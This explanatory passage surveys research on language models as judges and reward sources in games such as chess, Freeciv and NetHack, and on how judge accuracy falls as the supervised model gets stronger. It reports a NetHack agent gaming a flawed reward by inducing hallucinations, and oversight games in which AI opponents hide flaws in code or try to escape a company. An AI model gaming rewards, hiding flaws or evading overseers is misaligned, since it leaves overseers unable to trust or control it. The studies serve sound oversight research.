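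| GPT-5.6-Luna | 2.82 | 2.94 | 4.96 |
| C1-4B | 2.48 | 2.16 | 4.94 |

C1-4B, which lost all 32 of its games, scored 4.94 for fluency, while QUEEN, by far the strongest player, had the lowest fluency score. The judge still gave C1-4B the lowest marks for chess content, so good prose did not mislead it when it had an engine's analysis and separate questions to answer. A single grade would have hidden much of the difference. Averaging the three scores produces a tie between QUEEN and Luna at 3.57, although QUEEN is rated 875 points higher and could expect more than 99% of the points in a match between them.

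QUEEN's low score for chess ideas shows that a strong player's explanations can also be unreliable. In one sample, QUEEN describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, although no knight starts there. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that such errors can survive the training rounds because merging analyses passes them on and the Stockfish checks cover only moves and evaluations.

GPT-5.6-Sol was both the judge in this test and one of the models judged. It gave its own explanations the highest score for chess ideas, 3.61, ahead of Gemini, which was the stronger player. Its explanations may have been better, but language models are known to prefer their own writing, which could also explain the result.

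## Language models that judge a civilization-building game

Researchers can check a verdict on a chess position against Stockfish, but Freeciv has no engine of comparable strength. Liu and colleagues therefore had to create a reference standard before they could test any judge.

In Freeciv, each player founds cities, researches technologies, builds armies and wonders, and negotiates or fights with the other players. In the study, a language model controlled one of four civilizations on a map of 1,000 tiles, playing against the game's built-in bots. It could see only what its own units and cities had explored. The game keeps a running score for each player based on citizens, technologies, wonders, culture and similar quantities, and the model's task was to maximize its score after 120 turns.

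The visible score in this game is the running score, which can mislead. Under the rules the researchers mainly used, creating a group of settlers takes two citizens from a city. Sending out settlers therefore lowers the score at first, although the new city may be worth far more than two citizens by the end of the game.

### Labels from replays

Liu and colleagues measured the value of a position by saving the game, having the built-in bots play it to the end eight times with different random events each time, and averaging the player's final scores. They labeled the higher-valued of two positions "better" if the difference was more than twice its standard error, and dropped the pair otherwise.

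Suppose position A has a visible score of 30 and its replays end with an average of 50, while position B has a visible score of 24 and its replays end with an average of 59. If the final scores in each set of eight replays have a standard deviation of 6, each average has a standard error of 6/√8, or about 2.1, and the difference between them has a standard error of about 3. The difference of 9 is three times that, so the pair counts and B gets the label. A and B are also a trap pair, because the position with the higher visible score leads to the worse outcome:

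visible score(A) > visible score(B), but average final score(A) < average final score(B)

In an ordinary pair, the visible score and the outcome favour the same position.

These labels don't depend on any language model's opinion. They measure a position's practical value for players as strong as the bots, not its value under perfect play. A stronger player might make more of a large, undeveloped territory, in which case some of the labels would be wrong for that player. Liu and colleagues also took some labels from games their own model had played. Each of those positions had only one ending instead of eight, so the researchers required a difference of at least six points.

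In *CivBench*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took a related approach to the commercial game Civilization V. They trained estimators on completed games to predict each player's chance of winning, and used them to evaluate language models. Replays give more information about a single position than these estimators do, because they show how much of the outcome was luck.

### How often the visible score misleads

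Liu and colleagues applied the same procedure to seven other games, replaying each position 20 to 100 times. The table shows the share of trap pairs in each game.

| Game | Visible score | Trap pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Othello | lead in discs | 68% |
| Go (9 by 9 board) | lead in area | 39% |
| 2048 | running score | 31% |
| Freeciv | running score | 26% |
| Hearts | penalty points compared with the other players | 18% |
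| Chess | lead in material | 16% |
| Catan | public victory points | 14% |
| Backgammon | lead in the race | 8% |

In Othello, players turn over each other's discs, and a large lead can disappear in the last few moves. Strong players often keep few discs until late in the game, so someone who always preferred the position with fewer discs would be right about two thirds of the time. In chess, someone who only counted material would be right in 84% of the pairs.

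These shares depend on who plays. The chess games and replays came from a version of Stockfish deliberately weakened to make mistakes, and the Go and backgammon games came from a deliberately weak program that chose one move in ten at random. A player who often blunders will not get full value for a sacrificed piece, so traps might be more common in games between strong players.

Traps also become rarer as a Freeciv game goes on. Their share falls from 55% in the first tenth of the game to 8% in the last, when little time is left for an investment to pay off. In chess, the share peaks at 21% in the third tenth and ends at 2%. In Go, it peaks at 58% in the middle of the game.

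Longer games may have more traps. In a separate set of Freeciv games on a small map, the trap share rose from 30% in 60-turn games to 54% in 80-turn games, and the average correlation between the running score and the final score fell from 0.81 to 0.12. But there were only ten games of each length. Length also cannot be the only cause, because the trap share was 26% in the main experiment's 120-turn games.

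The model's own decisions were enough to produce traps. Liu and colleagues also compared games that their model had played from the same saved position, with the same map and opponents, at the same turn. Up to turn 69, between 18% and 23% of these pairs were traps, and after that 7% to 10%. Using the same saved position ruled out differences in starting conditions. Without that control, a player with a poor start on a rich map could be behind on points but have better prospects, for reasons that have little to do with anyone's decisions.

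### Off-the-shelf judges and a judge trained on replays

The judges received two positions as text, with every player's score and what was known of their gold, technologies, cities and units. They had to say which position would lead to the better final score, and they answered each question twice, with the order of the positions reversed the second time. The test set had 300 trap pairs and 300 ordinary pairs from games that the researchers had kept out of training. The five GPT models then judged all the trap pairs again, with a sentence in the prompt warning that the visible score can mislead and only the future outcome counts.

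| Judge | Ordinary pairs | Trap pairs | Trap pairs, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 76.6% | 26.0% | – |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 79.2% | 25.8% | 31.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80.5% | 26.2% | 34.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82.3% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 80.2% | 33.0% | 37.8% |
| GPT-6-astra | 81.8% | 34.3% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, trained on replays | 87.8% | 77.5% | – |

A judge that scores below 50% on trap pairs is not necessarily worse than guessing at random. The running score is right in most Freeciv pairs, so a sensible judge gives it some weight and will therefore do worse on pairs selected because the score is wrong. A more informative measure is how often a judge sides with the score in ordinary pairs, where the score is right, compared with trap pairs, where it is wrong. GPT-6-astra chose the higher-scoring position in 82% of ordinary pairs and 66% of trap pairs. GPT-5.6-luna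 did so in 79% and 74%, so it could hardly tell the two kinds of pairs apart. The judge trained on replays sided with the score in 88% of ordinary pairs and only 23% of trap pairs.

The warning raised accuracy on trap pairs by 3 to 9 points. This gain may overstate the warning's value, because the researchers repeated the test only on trap pairs. A model that responds to the warning by relying on the score less often overall will do better on traps and worse on ordinary pairs, without getting any better at telling them apart.

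The trained judge started from the seven-billion-parameter model in the first row of the table and learned from 10,800 pairs labeled by outcome. The text it received was no richer than the text given to the much larger models, so they already had the information needed to recognise most traps. They lacked knowledge of how the quantities affect the final score, and may have little experience of the game. In *CivBench* (2026), a different benchmark with the same name that uses Civilization VI, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 together lost 20 of 23 games.

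Liu and colleagues removed parts of the text to find out what the trained judge relied on. With every score hidden, it was right on 68.7% of trap pairs, compared with 77.8% for the full text on the same, larger set of 600 pairs. Given only the scores, it was right on 11.3% of trap pairs and 84.2% of ordinary pairs, close to the result of always choosing the higher score. The judge therefore weighed the score against other evidence in the text.

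How the model is trained also seems to matter. The researchers trained another copy of the same small model to predict each position's final score, and then compared the predictions for the two positions in each pair. On 200 of the trap pairs, this version was right 52.0% of the time, and the judge trained on comparisons was right 68.8% of the time. The score predictions correlated fairly well with the outcomes of the training positions (0.77) but hardly at all with those of new ones (0.16). However, the score-predicting version had only 2,583 training positions, so the comparison is not quite even.

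Much of the trained judge's advantage disappeared when the rules changed. Freeciv's older "classic" rules differ in, for example, how cities grow and what settlers cost. On trap pairs from games under those rules, the trained judge scored 59.2%, far above the untrained small model's 24.1%. GPT-6-astra scored 48.8% on a sample of these pairs, and the difference between it and the trained judge could be due to chance. On ordinary pairs, the trained judge scored 74.1%, below the 81.8% of its own untrained version. Some of what the judge learned from outcomes evidently holds only under the rules it was trained on.

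### The same pairs with a model's labels

Unlike the off-the-shelf models, the judge trained on replays had both training on the task and labels based on outcomes. To separate the effects of these two differences, Liu and colleagues trained two judges on the same 3,592 pairs. One learned from the replay labels, and the other from GPT-5.6-sol's answers, as in ordinary AI feedback.

| Training labels | Ordinary pairs | Trap pairs |
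|---|---|---|
| Replays | 85.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol's preferences | 76.3% | 39.1% |

GPT-5.6-sol agreed with the replays on 67.8% of the training pairs, but on only 48.9% of the traps among them. It scored 33.0% on the test traps, and the judge trained on its preferences had much the same weakness, so practice at comparing Freeciv positions was not enough.

The result comes from one training run for each kind of label and is quite uncertain. The 95% intervals for trap pairs are 48% to 68% for the replay labels and 24% to 48% for the model's labels, so they just touch. When the researchers instead evaluated each judge at the point in training where it did best on traps, the scores were 69.2% and 44.4%, and the intervals no longer overlapped.

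### How overall accuracy depends on the share of traps

People usually describe a judge by its overall accuracy, but that figure depends on how many traps are in the test. If t is the share of trap pairs, a the judge's accuracy on ordinary pairs and b its accuracy on trap pairs, then

overall accuracy = (1 − t) × a + t × b

Liu and colleagues report a and b for five language models in chess and Othello, using 300 pairs of each kind per game. The overall figures in the next table come from the formula, using the trap shares that the researchers measured (16.0% in chess and 68.2% in Othello), and do not appear in their paper.

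| Judge | Chess, ordinary | Chess, traps | Chess, overall | Othello, ordinary | Othello, traps | Othello, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.8% | 15.7% | 81% | 84.7% | 18.8% | 40% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 86.2% | 31.5% | 77% | 81.5% | 26.3% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 89.2% | 35.2% | 81% | 78.5% | 63.7% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.3% | 48.5% | 82% | 79.7% | 52.2% | 61% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 67.7% | 59.8% | 66% | 49.2% | 81.3% | 71% |
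| Always the higher visible score | 100% | 0% | 84% | 100% | 0% | 32% |

In chess, GPT-5.4-mini's overall accuracy is 0.84 × 0.938 + 0.16 × 0.157, or about 81%, and GPT-5.6-sol's is 0.84 × 0.677 + 0.16 × 0.598, or about 66%. GPT-5.6-sol is almost four times as accurate on traps, but it is much less accurate overall because it is wrong more often on ordinary pairs, which make up 84% of the total. It would overtake GPT-5.4-mini only if traps made up more than about 37% of the pairs. Traps exceed that share in Othello, where GPT-5.6-sol has the best overall result of the five judges and GPT-5.4-mini has the worst.

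None of the five models beats simple material counting in chess, so choosing a chess judge by overall accuracy on these pairs would mean choosing the material count. But the material count is wrong about every trap, which makes it a poor preference labeler, because the traps are where the model in training most needs information it cannot get from the board.

GPT-5.6-sol's weak result on ordinary chess pairs is surprising because the model chose sound moves in most of the positions Bhaskar and colleagues gave it. The task may have contributed, since Liu and colleagues changed only the name of the game in their Freeciv prompt and paired positions from unrelated chess games. In Othello, the model preferred the position with fewer discs in 81% of trap pairs and 51% of ordinary pairs, so part of its success on traps came from a general tendency not to favor the position with more discs.

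For a judge that is better than chance on ordinary pairs and worse than chance on traps, there is a share of traps at which its verdicts are worth no more than a coin toss. Setting the overall accuracy to 0.5 and solving for t gives

t = (a − 0.5) / (a − b)

For GPT-6-astra in Freeciv, this is 0.318/0.475, or about 0.67. For GPT-5.6-luna it is about 0.55, which is also the share of traps in the first tenth of a Freeciv game. If GPT-5.6-luna's accuracy on each kind of pair were the same at every stage, its verdicts on that first tenth would carry no information.

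At the average Freeciv trap share of 26%, the formula gives 65% for GPT-5.6-luna, 69% for GPT-6-astra and 85% for the judge trained on replays. Always choosing the higher score gives 74%, so on such a mixture a developer would do better using the scoreboard than either off-the-shelf model.

### Training a player with the judge

To compute rewards, Liu and colleagues converted the judge's comparisons into an estimated final score for each position. The judge compared the current position with four reference positions from about the same turn, whose final scores were known. The average probability that the current position is better determines where the estimate falls among those four scores. If the reference scores are 10, 18, 24 and 36 and the average probability is 50%, the estimate is 21, halfway between the middle two scores. The reward for a decision depends mainly on how the estimate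 changes over the following turns, with the actual final score used at the end.

The researchers compared this reward with two simple ones, one that uses only the final score and one that uses the running score in place of the judge's estimate. The player was Qwen3-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters. It trained in four phases, on positions with 20, 40, 80 and finally the full 120 turns left, and each phase continued training from where the previous one had ended. The table shows how much its average final score improved in each phase and what it scored over full games at the end, averaged over three training runs. In the last two rows, the reward shifts to the judge at around turn 35 of each game.

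| Reward | 20 turns left | 40 left | 80 left | 120 left | Final score, full games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | 0.53 | 7.11 | 5.04 | 2.87 | 23.2 |
| Running score | 2.72 | 3.68 | 0.83 | 4.87 | 23.3 |
| Judge trained on replays | 0.62 | 3.61 | 8.94 | 2.77 | 21.3 |
| Running score, then judge | – | – | – | 5.21 | 22.4 |
| Final score only, then judge | – | – | – | 5.15 | 23.4 |

The judge was most useful in the phase with 80 turns left, where it produced a gain of 8.94 points, compared with 5.04 for the final score alone. Those games start at turn 40, when traps are still common and the judge can already distinguish good positions from bad ones. In each of the three runs, the judge produced a larger gain than either simple reward.

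Some of that gain was probably catching up, because players trained with the judge had improved less in the previous phase. The run with the largest gain, 11.6 points, finished this phase at 52.4, the lowest result of any player trained with a single reward. It must have started at about 40.8, almost the same as the untrained model's score of 40.7 from the same positions.

Between turns 10 and 29, the judge's estimates barely predicted the final scores. Their rank correlation with those scores was about 0.1, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation, while the running score's was about 0.35. From turn 30 to turn 69, the judge's correlation rose to between 0.4 and 0.6, but the running score's stayed higher through the end of the game. The judge could still add information that the running score lacked, most of all in the phase with 80 turns left.

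This explains why the researchers used a simple reward for the first part of each full game and the judge for the rest. When they reversed the order for the judge and the final score, the gain in the last phase fell from 5.15 to 1.76 points, though they tried this in only two runs.

The judge recognised three quarters of the traps, compared with a third for frontier models, but training with it made no measurable difference to the player's final score in full games. The three versions trained with the judge scored 21.3 to 23.4 points, and the two trained with simple rewards scored 23.2 and 23.3. The version trained with the judge alone was also eliminated in 9.7% of its games, compared with about 4% for those trained with simple rewards. All five scored far higher than the untrained model (7.4) and the best of several methods that only changed the prompt (13.2).

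One possible reason is that the last phase is when the judge has to handle the early turns. Another is that the final score directly measures the goal, and the model can learn from it if it plays enough games. The final score would be a weaker alternative to the judge if games lasted much longer than 120 turns or took many resources to play.

Liu and colleagues did not train a player with the judge that had learned from GPT-5.6-sol's preferences. The judge's low accuracy on traps suggests that it would have guided a player poorly in the middle of the game, but experience with another game is a reason to be cautious about that inference.

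### Motif: a model's preferences in NetHack

In the exploration game NetHack, the player descends through a randomly generated dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. A complete game can take tens of thousands of moves. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to play NetHack using the preferences of Llama 2, an open language model with 70 billion parameters.

The game shows a short message on 10% to 20% of its screens, such as "The door opens." The researchers collected messages from games played by an ordinary learning agent and used Llama 2 to judge which of two messages, if either, was the better sign for the player. A reward model trained on these preferences then scored each message, and the reward shrank if the same message kept appearing. A separate agent, not the language model, chose the moves and learned to play by reinforcement learning.

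An agent trained only on this reward achieved a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. The agent trained on the score hurried down into the dungeon, because reaching new levels earns points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Llama 2's preferences killed more monsters, gained more experience and lived longer, which later earned it more points. The score in NetHack was thus misleading in the same way as in Freeciv, but here training on an off-the-shelf model's preferences avoided the problem.

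The Freeciv judges saw every player's score, but Llama 2 saw only the messages, so it could not base its judgments on the score. Liu and colleagues hid the scores only from their trained judge, so it is unknown whether hiding them would also have helped the off-the-shelf models.

The NetHack judgments were also easier. Each message describes a single event, and anyone who has read about such games knows that killing a monster is good and starving is bad. A Freeciv judge has to decide whether three more cities are worth more than two technologies and a larger army. Even a rough indication of progress was also a great help to the NetHack agents, because without the model's preferences they never succeeded in tasks that rewarded only reaching the third or fourth level of the dungeon.

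In one of these tasks, the agent succeeded more often when the labeler was the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 than when it was the 13- or 7-billion version. But when Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024) repeated the method with Llama 3.1 in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, they found no significant difference between 8 and 70 billion parameters on two NetHack tasks. They note that their tasks come from the very start of the game, where an agent sees only a small fraction of the possible messages. A less capable judge may therefore be adequate for these tasks but not for later play.

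The method also led the agent to exploit a flaw in one task's reward. The agent had to find a character called the Oracle, deep in the dungeon. Trained on both the task's reward and the model's preferences, it succeeded in about 30% of games, where no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations. But when the researchers watched it play, they found that it almost never left the first level. It waited for a certain kind of mould, then killed and ate it, which causes hallucinations. It then stayed close to another monster without attacking, until the monster happened to look like the Oracle and the game registered a success. An agent trained on the task's reward alone never found this trick, because it did not survive long enough. The judge had made no obvious mistake in rewarding survival, but surviving longer let the agent exploit the flaw. When the researchers reworded the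 prompt, keeping nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to go down and look for the real Oracle.

A later system, *MaestroMotif* (Klissarov, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), divides the work into parts that are easier to judge. It uses five skills described in plain language, such as finding the stairs down or trading with shopkeepers. Llama 3.1's preferences provided a separate reward for each skill, and a larger version of the model wrote a program that decides when to use each one. This combination reached a branch of the dungeon called the Gnomish Mines in 46% of games. An agent trained on the game score plus a reward for reaching the Mines got there in 3%, and a language model that chose every move itself got there in 0.1%. Because the program also contributed to this result, it does not show how good the preferences were on their own.

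The gap between judging and playing also appeared in other settings. Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, compared both uses of language models in NetHack, Wordle, web tasks and robot arm control. Agents trained on a language model's preferences did as well as a model acting directly in the web tasks, and better in the other three settings. The rewards derived from those preferences also resembled the position values learned by well-trained agents more than those learned by agents with little training, as one would want from a judge that looks ahead.

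But this held only where the judge knew the subject. In one robot task, the agent succeeded in 15% of attempts, and the judge, a small model that works with images, understood the pictures poorly. Training the judge on about a hundred captioned pictures improved the agent considerably. In *What Is Worth Representing?* (2026), a version of Motif failed at a different step. The reward model predicted the language model's preferences correctly only 50.2% of the time, so its reward was noise even if the preferences were good.

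A reward can also be mostly right without helping agents win more often. In *LocusRL*, Luan, Xin and colleagues (2026) gave agents learning Connect Four an additional reward based on a language model's scores for individual moves. The scores agreed in direction with a rule-based reference for 79.8% of 9,954 stored entries. Over ten training runs, agents with and without this reward each won 133 of 200 games. One reason may be that, in the runs where the researchers measured coverage, the stored scores covered only about a third of the moves the agents looked up. Another may be that the model gave positive scores to 556 of 3,444 avoidable tactical errors.

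Luan and colleagues also tested a reward from hand-written rules, which reached the agents more reliably. Agents that learned only from the results of their games won 57.2% of their test games. With the rule-based reward added, they won 46.7%, and with that reward reversed, so that it punished what the rules considered good, they won 2.8%. The reward clearly affected the agents' play, but even the unreversed version did not help them win.

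## Judge accuracy as the skill gap grows

The Freeciv experiments compared several judges on the same positions, but did not show how one judge performs as the model it supervises gets better. Two studies from 2025 measured this more directly. In one, language models of different ability tried to outwit each other, and in the other, they checked each other's answers to problems with known solutions.

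### Overseers and their opponents

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) treats supervision as a game between an overseer, who acts as the judge, and an opponent that tries to get past it. Fourteen language models played both roles in most of the games. The researchers used the win rates to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. As in chess, the difference between the overseer's rating and the opponent's gives the expected result.

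They then compared these ratings with each model's general skill. Their measure of general skill was its rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The curve they propose has three parts:

- Below a general rating g₁, the task rating stays at a low level E₁, because the model cannot do the task at all. A toddler who is a little brighter than another still loses every chess game.
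- Between g₁ and g₂, the task rating is E₁ + α × (g − g₁), where g is the general rating. If α is 0.5, a model that gains 100 general points gains 50 points at the task.
- Above g₂, the task rating stays at a high level, because there is nothing left to improve. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw.

Engels and colleagues first tested the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by adding 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the three parts of the curve. Once a model had found the winning rule, further general skill did not help it.

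The four main games are closer to real supervision. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden enemy by talking and voting. In debate, two models argue for opposite answers and the overseer picks one. In the code game, the opponent hides a flaw in a working program, and the overseer says whether the program contains one. In Wargames, a simulated story, an AI system tries to escape from a company while the overseer tries to stop it. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that oversight succeeds when the opponent's general rating is 400 points higher than the overseer's.

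| Game | Overseer's rating as general skill rises | Opponent's rating as general skill rises | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | rises faster than the opponent's | rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | rises | about constant | 51.7% |
| Code with a hidden flaw | rises slightly | rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | rises | about constant | 9.4% |

At this gap the debate judge is almost useless, even though debate has by far the highest success rate, because an overseer that picked a side at random would be right half the time. In the other games random play would almost never succeed, so even a 10% success rate reflects some skill.

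The percentages are extrapolations, because the models' general ratings ran from 1103 to 1377 and no two models were 400 points apart. The strongest was a version of GPT-4o from early 2025, which is far weaker than current models. Engels and colleagues expect the success rates to fall further when the opponents are stronger.

The line in the code game is steep because better models more often wrote a flaw that worked and still passed the program's ordinary tests. Among the flaws that worked, those written by better models were no more likely to escape the overseer, so the steep line is less alarming than it first seems.

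### Supervision in several steps

If a judge cannot supervise a much stronger model, a developer could try a chain. The judge supervises a slightly stronger model, which then becomes the judge of the next one. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. Every step has to succeed, so the chances multiply. In the simplest case, where a point of general rating is worth one point at the task in both roles, their formula amounts to

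chance of success = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − a)/400))]^n

Here G is the total gap in general rating, n is the number of steps, and a is the overseer's advantage over an opponent of equal general skill. If G is 1,000 points and a is 600, oversight succeeds 9% of the time with one step, 41% with two, 62% with five and 58% with ten. Each step is more likely to succeed when it is smaller, but using more steps adds more chances to fail.

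The overseer's advantage, a, matters more than the number of steps. If a is zero and the gap is 400 points, one step succeeds 9% of the time and two steps succeed only 6% of the time, because each of the two is more likely to fail than succeed. Engels and colleagues prove that one step is always best when a is zero. When a is very large, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of the gap. In the code game, where opponents improve faster than overseers, two steps are best for a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps.

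Engels and colleagues did not run such a chain. Their formula treats the steps as independent and assumes that a model that passes one step can be trusted to judge the next. A systematic error would violate both assumptions. If the first judge overrates material in chess, the model it approves may overrate material too, and so may every later judge in the chain.

### Two ways for a judge to be wrong

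A win rate does not show whether a judge accepts too much or rejects too much. Two other measures do:

- The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the judge accepts.
- The true negative rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects.

A judge that accepts everything has a true positive rate of 100% and a true negative rate of 0%. Their average, called balanced accuracy, is 50%, the same as for a coin toss.

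Suppose a preference labeler checks a right answer and a wrong one separately, prefers the one it accepts, and tosses a coin if it accepts or rejects both. If its two verdicts are independent, its chance of preferring the right answer equals its balanced accuracy.

*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) measured both rates for GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model judged answers from all 15. There were 2,347 problems in mathematics, 1,196 that tested college-level knowledge and 901 that required reasoning about short texts. Every model attempted every problem 64 times. The paper measured a model's solving ability by its share of right answers, and a problem's difficulty by the average share across all the models.

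**Judges accepted a steadily larger share of correct solutions as problems got easier**, while the share of incorrect solutions they rejected showed no clear trend. This seems to be because judges often solve the problem themselves and compare answers. In one example, two people each have a bag with the same five balls, all of different colours. One moves a random ball into the other's bag, and then the other moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected a correct solution. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a solving mistake like this.

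A chess judge that compares each move with the move it would have chosen has the same difficulty, and hard positions contain more good moves that the judge could not have found.

**Stronger models made errors that were harder to detect.** On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the weak Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. The comparison used only problems on which every model had given at least one wrong answer, so the stronger model's errors did not simply come from harder problems. If the judge accepted 95% of right answers in both cases, its balanced accuracy would fall from about 82% to 56%.

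Zhou and colleagues also found that weak models often contradicted themselves, got basic arithmetic wrong or never reached a final answer. Strong models more often overlooked a case early on and then reasoned consistently to a wrong result. A judge can find the first kind of error by reading, but to find the second it has to notice the missing case.

This also means that a judge helps weaker models most. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 was 10.3 percentage points more accurate than the 9-billion version. When GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference shrank to 2.5 points.

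**A judge's own solving ability helped, but unevenly.** Over all problems, better solvers were better judges, and the relation was close to a straight line. It changed when the researchers separated the problems by difficulty:

- On medium problems the line was still straight, with correlations above 0.9.
- On hard mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5-72B about 40%, yet both had a balanced accuracy of around 70%.
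- On the easiest problems, Qwen3-32B and a small Qwen2.5 model both solved nearly everything, but their accuracy as judges differed by about 10 percentage points.

The last result is a reason not to choose a judge by its test scores. Models that solve every problem in a test all get the same score, but they may still differ as judges.

On hard multiple-choice questions, judges did worse than chance. Suppose each question has three options, and a judge always picks a wrong one and accepts only answers that match its own. It rejects every right answer and accepts half of the wrong ones, so its balanced accuracy is 25%.

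### Newer models

Most of these models are now old, but Zhou and colleagues repeated parts of the study with a 235-billion-parameter model and with two models that reason at length before answering. All of them were still better at recognising right answers to easy problems, and missed errors more often when strong models had made them.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar result with a different method. It measured how well a model's explanation helps a reader, in this case three small language models, tell whether the model's answer is right. Across seven models and five sets of questions, the most accurate models tended to score among the lowest, mostly because of their wrong answers. In a check with 40 mathematics answers, 19 students judged correctly 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the explanation.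 The check was too small to show that explanations do harm, but they did not help much.

*An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (Sun, Yeo and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest cases of models that produce answers better than they judge them. The researchers took correct solutions to mathematics problems and spoiled the reasoning while leaving the final answer right. They removed a necessary fact from the problem, shuffled the steps, deleted a step or replaced the argument with a circular one. Each of the nine models tested solved at least 94.7% of the original problems, but GPT-5 recognised only 51.6% of the spoiled solutions as flawed, and Claude Fable 5, which did best, recognised 83.4%.

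The models often worked out the answer, saw that the solution's final answer matched, and approved the rest. GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting it with an equation it did not contain. In open models, the researchers replaced the internal activity produced by a right final answer with the activity produced by a wrong one. Many verdicts flipped, so the right answer was part of what had caused them.

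The gap was much smaller for the 195 human participants, who solved 80.8% of their problems and recognised 74.5% of the spoiled solutions. They also spent less time grading than solving, while the models wrote more when grading spoiled solutions than when solving. The participants worked on only the easier problems, so their 74.5% is not directly comparable with the models' scores.

Whether a deleted step is a flaw depends on what the judge is supposed to check. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that judges of several sizes passed 78% to 99% of solutions with a deleted calculation, and notes that this is defensible if a reader can fill in the step. But the largest judge flagged 29.3% of solutions with an invented fact and only 4.7% of those with a missing step. A judge can see an invented fact on the page but has to reconstruct the argument to notice a missing step.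 A chess analysis that leaves out the opponent's best reply also has a missing step.

### When checking is easier than producing

A filled-in Sudoku is quick to check but can be slow to produce. The obvious way to check the product of two large matrices is to multiply them again, which saves the judge no work. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across 37 models and nine kinds of task. Filtering answers through a judge helped most with Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics. It helped less with questions about science or general knowledge, where a judge needs nearly the same knowledge as the model that answers.

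While a model is learning facts, it can still be better at judging them than at stating them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as a cure for a made-up disease. The models could confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted, but this difference usually disappeared with more training. When the researchers changed a fact, the models stated the new version but continued to accept the old one. A judge's advantage from recognising facts it cannot recall is therefore usually temporary, and the judge may accept outdated facts.

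*Hard2Verify* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence for difficult mathematics. Three strong models wrote solutions and then checked them step by step, and the share of steps they judged correctly was consistently higher than the share they had got right. The result shows only that the models did better than if they had approved every step, which would have made the two shares equal.

A judge's accuracy also depends on whose work it is checking. Lu and colleagues found that the more a judge's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Judges from a different model family therefore helped more. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested the extreme case, in which judges check their own answers, using questions about medical images. For all six judges, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was their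 own as when it was another model's. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 30% of other models' wrong answers would accept between 50% and 79% of its own.

Judges can also be too strict. In *VerifierBench* (2026), AI agents wrote programs to check solutions to a task. In all 36 set-ups, these programs were less reliable at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones, often because they checked for something the task did not require. Such a checker would reject a sound but unexpected strategy.

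### Short refutations and long proofs

In chess, a judge can show that a move is a blunder by finding one good reply, but to show that a quiet move is best, it has to rule out every alternative.

One can count the difference in a simplified game where each side always has 30 legal moves and the judge looks six plies ahead, starting with White's move. According to *Research Re* (2024), proving that one side can succeed requires the part of the tree that contains one move at each of that side's turns and every legal move at each of the other side's turns.

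- To refute one White move, the judge needs one good Black reply at each turn but has to consider all of White's answers. White has two more turns, which makes 30 × 30 = 900 lines.
- To prove that a White move is best, the judge has to refute the other 29 moves, which takes 29 × 900 = 26,100 lines. It also has to show that the move holds up against every defence. Black has three turns, which adds 30 × 30 × 30 = 27,000 lines, for a total of 53,100.

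The most efficient search for the best move, which happens to try the strongest moves first, would need 53,999 lines. Checking the quiet move therefore takes almost as much search as finding it. Refuting a blunder can take far fewer than 900 lines, because White may have only one sensible reply to a check or capture. A good move that wins by force can also have a short proof, which helps explain why Leela's evaluations so often favoured the right move in puzzles where its move choice was wrong.

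A judge can miss even a short refutation if it stops searching too early. *Understanding Sampling Style Adversarial Search Methods* (Ramanujan, Sabharwal and Selman, 2012) compared two-ply and eight-ply searches on 50 games between grandmasters. In 52% of the games, the two searches gave sharply different values for the best move in at least one position. In one position, Black was in check and the two-ply search moved the king into the corner. White could then advance a pawn and trap a rook, and Black would lose at least a queen and a rook for White's queen. The eight-ply search found a pawn move that prevented this.

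This suggests why a chess judge would miss more errors as the player improves. A beginner's mistake often loses a piece on the next move, which even a two-ply search can find. A grandmaster's mistake may take nine plies to punish, or may only leave a pawn weak thirty moves later. Mistakes with such delayed effects are more common in some games than in others. *Learning to Play* (2026) contrasts chess, where a single capture can change the evaluation sharply, with Go, where a move can have long-term effects that a short search does not find. In Freeciv, building too few cities is an error that no short sequence of moves refutes.

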